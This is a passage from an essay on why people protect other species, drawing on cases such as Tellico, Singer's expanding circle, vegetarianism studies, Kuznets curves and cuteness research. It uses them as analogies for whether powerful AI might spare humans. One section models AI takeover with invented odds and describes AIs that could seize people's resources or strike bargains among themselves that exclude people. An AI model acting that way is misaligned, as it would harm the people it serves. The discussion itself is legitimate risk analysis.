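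The area that lost protection altogether equals only about 2% of the land governments protect today, so most reserves have lasted, at least legally. A reduction doesn't always set conservation back. When Congress returned the National Bison Range to the tribes in 2020, it took the land out of the federal refuge system, but the bison stayed. And 78% of the cases date from 2000 or later, which may reflect better records as well as more pressure on reserves. Still, reductions for mines and dams are what we would expect if protection lasted only until somebody powerful wanted the land.

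### Does anyone have to care?

Conflict among people explains the timing of these events much better than any settled human attitude to nature. The dam's supporters won in September 1979 because they had found a procedure that let them win, not because Americans had stopped valuing fish since June 1978. Likewise, Rice's whale was no less endangered in March 2026 than it had been a year earlier, but different arguments had become useful to people in power.

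A struggle between groups of people doesn't explain why anyone takes the animals' side. Tellico is a poor test of this, because many of the dam's opponents had farms, fishing or ancestral sites to protect. The Rice's whale is a better one, because hardly anyone has seen one and the groups suing on its behalf own nothing in the Gulf that depends on it. They do raise money from such campaigns, but only because their donors want the whales to live. If nobody valued the survival of other species for its own sake, only fishermen and rival users of the sea would have opposed the oil companies.

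A few people who care about a species can be enough to protect it, as long as others obey the rules those people invoke. TVA had a virtually finished dam but kept the gates open for well over two years because a court ordered it to, and its directors didn't have to care about the fish the order protected.

A group arguably doesn't have to be unanimous to count as an agent. Someone on a diet also has conflicting desires, and we still say that they held back from the cake. But the dieter is also the one who goes without, whereas when a government protects a forest, the people who wanted the protection and the people who give something up for it may live on different continents. "Humanity spared the gorillas" is true in roughly the way that "the company cut its costs" is true after layoffs, and both statements leave out who bore the loss.

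### One AI or many

If human restraint comes from people checking one another, it matters a great deal whether the future has many powerful AI systems or one. For example, ten systems might run the world together, each with a 50% chance of caring whether humans live. These odds are invented, and we assume for now that the systems' values are independent of one another.

Suppose there are ten powerful AI systems, each with an independent 50% chance of caring about people. If all ten must consent before any of them can take the resources people depend on, one caring system is enough to protect people. The chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If any system can take those resources on its own, people are safe only if all ten care, and the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With one dominant system, the chance that people are safe is 50% under either rule.

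Having many powerful AI systems could be far better for people than having one if any of them can block harm by the others, or far worse if none can. Antarctica's minerals are like the first case, since any one of 26 governments can keep the mining ban in place. Whaling on the open sea was like the second, because a captain who spared a whale left it for a rival. The Endangered Species Act is somewhere in between, since a few litigants can stop a dam, but only until a majority changes the law.

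Real AI systems would probably not be independent. Developers train them in similar ways on much the same text, and many would be copies of one another. If all ten shared the same values, either all would care or none would, and the chance would return to 50% in every case. Thousands of AI systems may therefore disagree much less than thousands of campaign groups and oil companies do.

Unlike whales, people could vote, sue and decide which systems to build, at least at first, so they would not depend entirely on an AI taking their side. That advantage would shrink as the systems gained power, and a bargain among AIs could leave people out, as the plan for the gorillas left out the Batwa.

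Bostrom calls a single agent with no rivals at the top a "singleton". A singleton that cared about people could protect them more reliably than any legislature has protected a fish, since no election or competitor would force it to change course. If it did not care about them, nobody could challenge it in court. No agent in human history has had that much power, though a king with his own forest comes a little closer than Congress does. Polish kings reserved the last aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, for themselves, and excused villagers near the forest of Jaktorów from some of their duties in return for looking after the herd. The kings wanted the animals for royal hunts, so this was prudence rather than restraint. Their protection kept the aurochs alive there after they had vanished from the rest of Europe, but villagers' livestock still competed with them for grass, and the last one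 died in 1627.

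## Has moral concern for animals grown, and did reasoning cause it?

Conflicts among people explain much about when a species gets protection, but not why anyone cares about animals at all. People may come to care through reasoning. If so, and if that reasoning doesn't depend on anything unique to humans, an AI that reasons better than people might also come to care about other species.

### The expanding circle

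The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for this view in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with the social animals from which humans evolved, which already helped one another and held back in fights. He argues that once their descendants could reason, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group, and they could not persuade others by saying "it benefits me." A justification that the whole group can accept has to treat one's own interests as no more important than anyone else's.

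Singer thinks that people who reason find inconsistency hard to live with, so over time they extend their concern to other villages, nations and races. For example, a farmer who wants to divert a stream onto her own fields might give in when her neighbours object that her fields matter no more than theirs. If the whole village then diverts the stream away from the next village for its own benefit, the farmer is being inconsistent. She has already accepted that "it benefits me" isn't a good enough reason, and "it benefits us" is the same sort of reason. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people may step onto for a short ride and then find hard to leave before the top.

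Singer thinks moral concern should ultimately extend to every being that can feel pleasure or pain, because caring only about one's own species is as arbitrary as caring only about one's own race. He doesn't conclude that people should treat a mouse like a human, since humans have interests that mice lack, for example in their education and plans. He is unsure whether oysters feel anything.

One of Singer's historical examples is French inheritance law. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The revolutionary assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code then limited this protection to people from countries that gave the French the same protection, but France dropped that condition in 1819.

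Singer expected rational, social beings to tend toward impartiality "whether on earth or in some remote galaxy", though he accepted that other beings might face much stronger obstacles. If he is right, that is encouraging about AI, but his argument has two gaps.

It applies only to someone who claims to be in the right. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine could take people's land without ever claiming that this was justified, and it would not be contradicting itself. Singer more or less concedes this, since he asks which morality a group would choose and treats what is rational for an individual as a separate question. (In 1981 he also rejected the idea of moral truths that exist independently of anyone's interests. By the 2011 edition he was more open to objective truth in ethics.)

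The other gap is that people mostly have to justify themselves to those who can answer back. Foreigners could argue, trade and retaliate, but a pig can't, so any pressure to consider its interests has to come from other people. If reasoning stops extending moral concern at some point, we would expect it to stop at our own species.

### Laws against cruelty

Concern for animals is ancient. The Indian emperor Ashoka protected a list of wild species by edict in the 3rd century BC, and Jains have long tried to avoid killing any animal. But national laws against cruelty are fairly recent. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. It banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835, and many other countries later passed cruelty laws. The 1822 law required little of most owners. They could still work their animals hard and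 slaughter them, and they gained nothing from beating them for the sake of it.

Some legislators have since recognized in law that animals can feel. The European Union's treaties have described animals as "sentient beings" since 2009 and require governments to pay full regard to their welfare, though the same article also requires them to respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters as well as animals with backbones. It sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have taken animals' welfare into account, but it doesn't ban boiling lobsters.

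Bans on particular farming practices cost people more. Since 2012 the European Union has banned keeping hens in bare "battery" cages, which gave each bird slightly less space than a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers may still use "enriched" cages, which give each hen a perch, a nest and about a fifth more space than a sheet of A4. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters backed a law that bans the sale of eggs from caged hens and pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm is. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Voters had reason to expect higher prices and got little in return, so their vote was an act of restraint, if on a small scale. South Korea's ban on the dog meat trade, which takes effect in February 2027, is weaker evidence, because few South Koreans still ate dog when parliament passed it.

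Attitudes toward wild animals have also changed, at least in the United States. Michael Manfredo and colleagues surveyed almost 44,000 Americans in 2017 and 2018 about two sets of values. People with "domination" values believe wildlife exists mainly for people to use, while people with "mutualism" values see wild animals as something like members of their community who deserve care. In 19 western states with earlier data, domination had fallen by roughly 6% since 2004 and mutualism had risen by roughly 5%. Mutualism was more common in states with more education, but those states were also richer and more urban, so the survey can't show that education was the cause.

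### More than 80 billion animals a year

People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s. About nine in ten of these animals are chickens. The human population is about two and a half times as large as it was then, so the number of animals killed per person has roughly quadrupled. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019, about nine times as many as in 1990.

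Part of the increase comes from a shift in the kinds of animals people eat. A cow yields over a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with the same weight of chicken causes many more deaths. Chickens also usually have worse lives than beef cattle.

Concern for animals has grown in law and in surveys, but the number of animals that people confine and kill has grown much faster. Both can happen because welfare laws mostly regulate how people use animals and seldom forbid using them. A powerful AI with the same sort of concern for humans might outlaw cruelty to them and still use them for its own purposes.

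### Do more intelligent people spare more animals?

If reasoning produces concern for animals, better reasoners should show more of it. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) tested something close to this with 8,170 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. They took intelligence tests at age 10 and were interviewed at age 30, when 366 of them (4.5%) said they were vegetarian, though a third of these reported eating fish or chicken.

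The vegetarians had scored higher as children, by 5.5 IQ points among men and 5.0 among women. Gale and colleagues express the link as an odds ratio. The odds of being vegetarian are the chance that someone is vegetarian divided by the chance that they aren't. With every 15 points of IQ, these odds rose by a factor of 1.38. After allowing for sex, social class and qualifications, the factor was 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.36. For someone with a 4.5% chance of being vegetarian, that means:

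- Odds at the lower IQ: 0.045 ÷ 0.955 = 0.047
- Odds with 15 more points: 0.047 × 1.20 = 0.057
- Chance with 15 more points: 0.057 ÷ 1.057 = 5.4%

A large difference in intelligence is associated with a rise in vegetarianism from 4.5% to 5.4%. The adjusted figure may be slightly too low. If intelligent children become vegetarian partly because of what they learn at university, adjusting for qualifications removes some of the effect.

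Sex mattered far more than IQ. In this group, 6.4% of women were vegetarian, compared with 2.4% of men. If the link with IQ held across the whole range, a man would need to score more than 40 points higher than a woman to be equally likely to be vegetarian. Reasoning ability is very unlikely to explain that gap, since the women scored slightly lower on average than the men.

Gale and colleagues also didn't ask why people had given up meat. They began the study because vegetarians have less heart disease, and suggested that intelligent people might choose the diet for their health, which would be prudence rather than moral concern. Vegetarianism might also be one more lifestyle preference that varies with intelligence, like the choice of a newspaper.

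### What ethics professors eat

Ability may matter less than practice, so it is worth looking at people who reason about morality for a living. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives these results for the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork:

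| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought that eating it regularly was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average number of meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Even among the ethicists who thought eating mammals was bad, 27% had done so at that meal.

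People sometimes overstate this study by citing it as proof that moral reflection changes nothing. Ethicists reported eating meat at fewer meals each week than non-philosophers did, and were twice as likely to say they ate no mammals. But the weekly figures are less reliable than the answers about the last evening meal. Among the professors who said they ate mammal meat once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, though eating it once a week would imply 14% at most. When other researchers later repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, ethicists did report eating less meat than other professors.

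Neither result shows what studying ethics does to a person, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. The survey also covered only mammals, so an ethicist who had switched from beef to chicken would appear to have acted on their principles even though they were eating many more animals.

### Fifty minutes on the ethics of meat

An experiment can avoid the problem of who chooses to study ethics. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran one with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). About half read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes in a small class, and could watch an optional 11-minute film. The other half did the same with material on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected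 the first group to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable change.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down a little, and the effect lasted at least several weeks.

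One part of the experiment, however, didn't support the main result. The researchers also sent all the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. Only a third used them, and about 10% in each group chose a meal without meat or fish. Too few students used the vouchers for this to refute the main result.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* and got much the same result. Among 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while the share didn't change in a comparison group of 226 students. The researchers note that if all Americans ate 3% less meat, farms would raise 256 million fewer land animals a year. That implies a total of about 8.5 billion animals a year (256 million ÷ 0.03), or about 25 for every American.

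It is less clear that the students changed because of argument. In 2020 all the teachers who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some said so in class, so students may have been copying someone they liked. In 2023 the researchers also used teachers who ate meat, and showed the film to only half the students. The film made no difference to opinions but may have strengthened the effect on purchases. In the first experiment, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat also only weakly predicted what they bought. The correlation was −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in meat purchases (0.13² = 0.017).

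### Reasoning ability, knowledge and coordination

Students in a 50-minute class were given facts and arguments that other people had worked out over many years, but they did not become more intelligent. "Intelligence" can mean an individual's ability to reason, a society's accumulated knowledge, or people's ability to coordinate, and these have had rather different effects on animals.

Moral argument requires some ability to reason, but nearly all humans have had enough of that ability for as long as our species has existed. The people who killed the last moa were as clever as we are. Among modern people, those who reason better are at most slightly more likely to be vegetarian.

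Knowledge is the factor most likely to be necessary for restraint. An agent can't spare something for its own sake unless it knows that its actions do harm. Nobody could decide to save a species from extinction before people accepted that species can die out, and cooks had little reason to worry about lobsters while they believed that lobsters felt nothing. The belief needn't be scientific, or even true. An islander on Niue who obeys a *tapu* out of reverence only has to believe that the place is sacred. But restraint based on a false belief protects an animal only by luck, as the Algonquian belief in rebirth shows.

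Coordination is necessary when several parties could take the same thing, as with whales on the open sea. Similarly, a Californian who pays extra for eggs from uncaged hens has little effect on her own, whereas a majority vote binds every shop in the state. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, argues that moral progress in general should rely more on well-designed institutions than on wider sympathy, because sympathy runs out quickly. This fits the Tellico case, in which a court order protected a fish from people who didn't care about it. A single dominant AI would have no rivals to coordinate with, so this condition wouldn't apply to it.

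People may know what their actions will do to an animal and be able to act together, but to protect it they also have to care what happens to it. The European Union has a well-educated population, a treaty that recognises animals as sentient, and institutions that could ban battery cages in 27 countries at once, yet its farmers still raise and slaughter billions of chickens a year. The Soviet whaling fleet had trained biologists and central planning, and used them to kill whales faster.

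### Kindness as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that whether people care about outsiders depends largely on how safe they feel. They explain the idea with water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. The armour slows them down and uses energy, so they don't grow it in safe water.

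Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility toward outsiders develops in response to signs of danger. In the distant past, strangers could bring disease, raid a camp or compete for food, so distrusting them helped when such threats seemed likely. Being friendlier helped in safer times, because hostile groups lose the chance to trade and form alliances. People who grow up in security can therefore develop a more inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell call such a morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of the past.

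The theory is partly compatible with Singer's, since people who feel safe may be more willing to accept an argument's conclusions. But the two differ on what happens when conditions worsen. On a simple reading of Singer's escalator, people who have recognized that other beings' interests count should continue to recognize it. Buchanan and Powell expect concern to shrink if danger returns, or if enough people merely believe it has, and they warn that leaders may have an interest in spreading that belief. The Gulf of Mexico exemption, which Hegseth justified by the war with Iran, fits this pattern fairly well.

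Sauer objects that the theory makes inclusive morality least available in poor and violent places, where people need it most. If AI systems resembled us in this respect, those locked in competition would be least generous just when people were most exposed to them. A dominant AI would be very secure, but security only helps if the agent has some capacity for concern that fear was holding back. Humans inherited that capacity from social ancestors, but an AI that had never acquired it would remain indifferent however secure it was.

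Buchanan and Powell developed their theory mainly to explain how people treat other groups of people, and it fits farm animals less well. Chickens threaten no one, yet secure countries built factory farms. This doesn't refute Buchanan and Powell, because they claim only that security is necessary for inclusive morality, not that it is sufficient. Switzerland, for example, is very secure, but in September 2022, 63% of voters there rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years.

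## Does restraint come with wealth?

Money makes it easier to get the security that Buchanan and Powell have in mind, so one might expect concern for other species to grow with income. According to the affluence hypothesis, hungry people will eat the last deer if they have to, but people begin to pay for protecting nature once their own needs are met. *Economic prosperity, biodiversity conservation, and the environmental Kuznets curve* (Mills and Waite, 2009) explains that some economists go further and argue that growth eventually makes up for the damage it does. If these economists are right, an agent with enormous wealth might be fairly safe to live alongside.

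### The environmental Kuznets curve

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger applied the idea to pollution in 1991. On an environmental Kuznets curve, damage increases with income per person up to a turning point and then declines.

The curve fits some kinds of air pollution. A poor town builds coal-fired factories and the air gets dirty. When its residents become richer, they vote for filters and cleaner fuel, and the air clears soon after the smoke stops. But these residents breathe the air they pay to clean, so even a perfect fit for smog would be evidence of prudence rather than restraint.

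Species don't come back in the same way. Dietz and Adger (2003) argue in *Economic growth, biodiversity loss and conservation effort* that the number of species in a country can at best stop falling as income rises, because new species evolve far too slowly to replace the lost ones.

Mills and Waite think this goes a little too far, because cutting down a forest doesn't kill all its doomed species at once. Biologists estimate the eventual loss with the formula S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, c is a constant and z is often about 0.25. If a country clears half its forest, the share of species that can survive is 0.5^0.25 = 0.84, so 16% will eventually die out. If 2.5% of the remaining doomed species die out each year, which is a plausible rate, half of them (8% of the original species) will be gone after about 28 years. If the country has become rich by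 then and restores the forest to 80% of its original area, there is room for 0.8^0.25 = 95% of the original species, which is more than the 92% still alive. This assumes that the new forest is as good as the old, though it can take many decades to become so. A country that got rich quickly enough could therefore save some of the doomed species.

### Do richer countries lose fewer species?

Dietz and Adger looked for a link between income and species loss in 34 tropical countries from 1972 to 1992. Nobody had counted species year by year, so they estimated the losses from forest area with the formula above. They concluded that there was no Kuznets curve. But their results linked higher income with slightly more surviving species, and they attributed this link to poor data. The study is therefore weak evidence either way.

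Mills and Waite reanalysed the data and at first found some support for the curve, because a few of the richest countries had lost forest relatively slowly. One of them, Gabon, had oil to sell and few people, so it may have kept its forest for reasons unrelated to what its citizens would pay to protect. Mills and Waite therefore allowed for fixed differences between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself in other years. Most of the support then disappeared or reversed. None of the five richest countries in the sample had regained forest over the period.

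Other researchers have counted threatened species instead. In 2001, Robin Naidoo and Wiktor Adamowicz found a Kuznets curve for birds, but the number of threatened plants, amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates rose with income. A 2005 study found some support for the curve in birds and mammals. Lawson and Nguyen-Van (2018), in *Economic growth and biodiversity*, found an upside-down U for threatened animals and plants, but *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* cites five multi-country studies that found no such curve. Perhaps wealth helps the animals people like best but does little for other species.

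A weakness of these counts is that a country can have many threatened species simply because it has many species. Rodrigues, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Spatially Explicit Trends in the Global Conservation Status of Vertebrates*, instead looked at 887 bird, mammal and amphibian species that had moved between Red List categories. They divided the credit or blame for each change among countries according to their share of the species' range. A country's income per person was not significantly related to its result. The United States and Australia were among the worst performers, and Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania were among the best.

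That is evidence against the affluence hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Americans and Australians are especially greedy. In both countries the main cause was invasive species, such as the mosquito-borne malaria that kills Hawaiian birds and a fungus that kills Australian frogs. Nobody profits from either disease, and there is no reliable cure yet for a rich country to buy.

### What conservation money does

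The best evidence for the affluence hypothesis comes from conservation spending. Developed countries account for 94% of domestic conservation spending, according to *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues, 2017). They also have most of the world's money, so spending as a share of output is a fairer measure. By that measure, the average European country spent about two and a half times as much as the average African country and ten times as much as the average South American one. Rich countries also provided $15.4 billion for biodiversity in poorer countries in 2022, though much of the recent growth in this funding came through loans, according to *As Threats to Biodiversity Soar, Governments Must Boost Conservation Funding* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2024).

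Conservation spending seems to reduce biodiversity loss. In *Reductions in global biodiversity loss predicted from conservation spending* (2017), Waldron, Miller and colleagues scored 109 countries on their part in the decline of birds and mammals between 1996 and 2008. If a bird with 70% of its range in Peru and 30% in Ecuador dropped one Red List category, Peru's score would rise by about 0.7 and Ecuador's by 0.3. They modelled how the scores depended on conservation spending, economic growth, farming and population, and estimated that the spending had reduced losses by 29% in the median country. The spending totalled $14.4 billion between 1992 and 2003, or about $1.2 billion a year, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Conservation funding works’*.

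Waldron and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't measure could explain part of the effect. For example, a government that spends a lot on parks may also be better at catching poachers. But the model predicted scores quite accurately for countries whose data weren't used to fit it.

In the same model, faster economic growth went with greater losses, except in the poorest countries, and growing pressure made conservation more expensive. To halve its losses, Peru would have needed an extra $4.6 million a year under the conditions of 1992 to 2003, and $5.7 million, or 24% more, under those of 2001 to 2012. Conservation spending also did more good in poor countries than in rich ones. So the study is good evidence that paying for conservation helps, but it gives no reason to expect growth to help unless people spend some of the proceeds on conservation.

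### Forests that grew back

Optimists also point to the return of forests, which have spread again in much of Europe and the eastern United States. France has roughly twice as much forest as it had in the early 19th century. In many places this happened because farmers gave up poor hillsides that could no longer compete with better land. These farmers resemble the mining company that stays out of the mountains because the ore wouldn't pay for the road. Large animals have also returned to many European countries. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to changes in society and land use, which led people to hunt less for food and kill fewer predators.

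Wealth helped forests by providing substitutes. A household that heats with gas doesn't need to strip the nearest woods for fuel, and fertiliser lets farmers grow the same amount of wheat on less land. People then give up less by protecting forests, so even those who care only a little about them may support protection. But a forest that survives only because of substitutes is no safer than the snails at the imaginary lake.

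Some of the farming has also moved abroad, so a rich country that counts only the wildlife within its borders can easily overestimate its own restraint. In 2025 Andrew Balmford and colleagues estimated what would happen if Britain returned a sizeable area of arable land to nature. Farmers in countries such as Australia and Ukraine would grow more to replace the lost crops, and because those countries have more species, the damage there could be five times the benefit to British wildlife, the University of Cambridge reports. Restoring soybean farms in Brazil, by contrast, could do about five times more good than harm.

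### Why Botswana came first

Lindsey and colleagues ranked 152 countries by their contribution to conserving large land animals, which they defined as carnivores of at least 15 kilograms and other animals of at least 100. The index multiplies three things together:

- how many large species a country has and how much of its land they occupy
- how much of that land is under strict protection
- the share of output that the country spends on conservation at home and abroad

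Botswana came first, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe. About 70% of African countries scored above the world average. Countries that scored above the average had a mean price-adjusted income of about $15,600 per person, compared with $24,100 for those below it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though incomes varied widely within both groups.

This ranking is weaker evidence that poor countries try harder than people often claim, because the first part of the index mostly measures what a country has inherited. In the average African country, the ranges of the large plant-eaters add up to 324% of the land area, so a typical spot has about three species. The European figure is 84%. Multiplying the averages for plant-eaters and carnivores gives Africa a lead of more than eleven to one, far more than Europe could make up by spending two and a half times as much.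 Africa kept more of its large animals through the Ice Age extinctions, long before modern conservation began.

Self-interest also accounts for some of the effort. Bangor University's *Affluent countries contribute less to wildlife conservation* attributes African countries' large contribution to conservation partly to tourism, which it describes as an economic lifeline in poorer regions.

Farmers who live near elephants and lions lose crops, cattle and sometimes their lives. Lindsey and colleagues note that people in developed countries have sometimes refused to live with dangerous animals while expecting poorer people to do so. Norway is rich and scores well for a European country, but its spending on predators probably includes money to keep their numbers down. A country also doesn't have to be rich to spend on conservation. Namibia was among the top five countries for the share of economic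 output it spent on conservation, along with Denmark, Italy, Canada and Switzerland.

### Habitat destroyed through imports

Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove of Princeton University measured the damage that rich countries do to wildlife habitat abroad. They estimated how much habitat more than 7,500 species of birds, mammals and reptiles lost between 2001 and 2015, identified the industries responsible, and traced the products to the countries that consumed them. If a tenth of the soy from a cleared forest fed German pigs, for instance, they would attribute a tenth of the lost habitat to Germany.

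Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025) reports that 24 rich countries caused 13% of the world's loss of forest habitat through what they consumed from abroad. The United States alone caused 3%. The 24 countries did 15 times more damage abroad than at home. Of 404 critically endangered species, 95% lost habitat over the study period, and consumption in the 24 countries accounted for one-sixth of that loss.

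Part of the 15-to-1 ratio reflects history. A country that cut down most of its old forest centuries ago has little left to destroy at home, whatever its people now think of wildlife. If imports by these countries caused 13% of the loss, most of the loss had other causes. West, Rabeschini and Singh (2025), in *The global deforestation footprint of agriculture and forestry*, list Brazil and Indonesia alongside China, the United States and Europe as the economies responsible for most deforestation linked to farm and forest products.

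Tracing blame through trade can also go wrong. Wiebe and Wilcove found that rich countries had done a surprising amount of harm in Madagascar, and Wiebe suggested that vanilla exports might be part of the reason. In April 2026 Dominic Martin and colleagues replied that vanilla grows only in the northeast of the island, often under trees, and that most of the forest loss comes from families clearing land to grow rice, according to the Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026). If Martin and colleagues are right, the figure for critically endangered species may be somewhat too high, since many of those species live in Madagascar. The general finding doesn't depend on vanilla, though, because people in rich countries plainly use a lot of land abroad.

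### Three effects of getting richer

Suppose the family at the imaginary lake becomes ten times richer. They have time to enjoy the char and may care more about keeping it alive. Leaving it alone also costs them a smaller share of their income. But they can now do more damage, because they can afford a motorboat, a house on the beach where the char spawns, and fish from other people's lakes.

A household can therefore become more generous and more harmful at the same time. Suppose every $1,000 it spends destroys one square metre of habitat, and every $1 it gives to conservation saves one square metre.

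| Income | Share given | Habitat destroyed | Habitat saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 10 m² | 5 m² | 5 m² |
| $100,000 | 0.08% | 100 m² | 80 m² | 20 m² |

The richer household gives a larger share of its income and still does four times as much net damage. With these invented numbers, a household at any income would have to give 0.1% to offset the damage it does. Net damage falls as wealth rises only if people become generous enough to get close to that threshold, or if they find ways of living that use less habitat.

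So far, the power to do damage that comes with wealth has usually outweighed its other two effects. Since 1850 the world has become much richer, and the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The other two effects are easiest to see in the money that rich countries spend on conservation and in the recovery of some popular animals at home. But rich countries have also turned down cheap opportunities to protect nature. For example, they paid almost nothing toward leaving the Yasuní oil in the ground, and voters in Ecuador, a much poorer country, later chose to bear the cost.

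Where wealth does lead to restraint, it seems to do so by helping people act on a concern they already have. Comparing countries can't settle this, because every country has some people who care about animals. A company run only for profit is a better test. In Clark's model of whaling, the owner's wealth doesn't affect the decision. If killing every whale is the most profitable choice, it is the most profitable for rich and poor owners alike. A rich owner could more easily afford to spare the whales, but would do so only if they wanted the whales to live.

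## Which evolved feelings does conservation draw on?

If wealth only helps people act on a concern they already have, the concern still needs an explanation. One hypothesis is that it is a by-product of evolution. Natural selection gave humans feelings that helped them raise children and live in groups, and animals can arouse the same feelings. A related idea is that humans evolved to like living things in general. If conservation rests on such feelings, people should favour the species that arouse them most, and a mind with a different history might never take up conservation.

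### Animals that look like babies

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the "baby schema", a set of features that make people want to look after whatever has them. They include a large head with a domed forehead, big eyes set low in the face, chubby cheeks and short, thick limbs. Human infants die without years of care, so adults who responded strongly to these features would have raised more children. The response didn't have to be limited to babies, because fussing over a robin does little harm compared with ignoring a baby, who may die.

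Adult animals can seem cute too. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) points out that Lorenz's drawings compared cute species with less cute ones, such as a jerboa with a hare. If the adults of a species have round heads and big eyes, its members can benefit from looking cute throughout their lives.

There is good evidence that the response carries over to animals. When researchers altered photographs of adult cats to make the faces more infant-like, people found them cuter. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) reports that children aged three to six looked longer at human, dog and cat faces altered in a similar way. A baby also seems less cute to people who have just looked at very cute babies. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* found that looking at very cute puppies had the same effect, which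 suggests that people judge the cuteness of both through the same mental process.

It is less clear that the response is inborn. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which babies of three and a half and six months looked longer at adults than at other babies, and studies of older children differ by several years on when a preference for infants appears. The response also doesn't correspond very closely to youth in other species. Relative to their faces, kittens have slightly smaller eyes than adult cats, whereas human babies have larger eyes than human adults. This counts against the idea that all young mammals send the same signal, but it fits the idea that people are responding to a resemblance to human babies.

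A bigger problem for conservation is that people can find an animal cute without giving anything up to protect it. Chicks fit Lorenz's description about as well as any animal does, yet people kill more chickens than all other land animals put together.

### Empathy for similar species

Empathy is usually thought to have evolved because it helped people cooperate. It depends on reading faces, voices and movements, so we would expect people to feel it most for animals that resemble humans.

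Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested this online with photographs of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. They left out young animals, so the baby schema can't explain the results. They also left out domesticated animals, which people have bred to their own taste. Each participant saw 22 pairs of photographs. Some said which of the two organisms' feelings they could understand better, and the others said which organism they would save if both were in danger of death. The analysis covered 2,347 European adults.

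A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell steadily with the time since a species' ancestors split from ours, which is about 6.7 million years for chimpanzees and 1.5 billion for plants. The decline levelled off at around 611 million years (95% confidence interval 518 to 703 million), so people found plants about as hard to empathise with as relatives of jellyfish. Scores for saving a life followed much the same pattern. Their correlation with the empathy scores was 0.87, so one set accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the other (0.87² = 0.76).

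Miralles and colleagues think people respond to visible similarities, such as a head with two eyes, since they can't see evolutionary distance in a photograph. Species more closely related to us tend to share more of these similarities. People's willingness to save a species didn't always match their empathy for it. They were much less willing to save the tick than its empathy score would suggest, and more willing to save the oak and the great white shark.

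The experiment's main weakness is that it measures only which species people prefer, not how much they care. Somebody who wouldn't give any money to save either animal still had to click on one. The participants were also all European, though *Cross-Cultural Awareness and Attitudes Toward Threatened Animal Species* found "strikingly similar" attitudes to animals among people from several parts of the world who were living in Qatar.

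In *The influence of empathy with nature on pro-environmental behaviors in young children*, a 2026 experiment, researchers led some children to feel empathy with nature. These children then donated more of their stickers and candies than a control group did. The sacrifice was small, but the experiment shows that empathy can cause generosity, which a survey can't do.

### Is there an inborn love of living things?

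The biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed in 1984 that humans have an innate emotional bond with other living organisms, which he called "biophilia". It would have evolved because our ancestors depended on plants and animals for nearly everything, and people who found them fascinating learned more about them and survived better. Unlike the baby schema and empathy, biophilia could in principle extend to a fern or a beetle.

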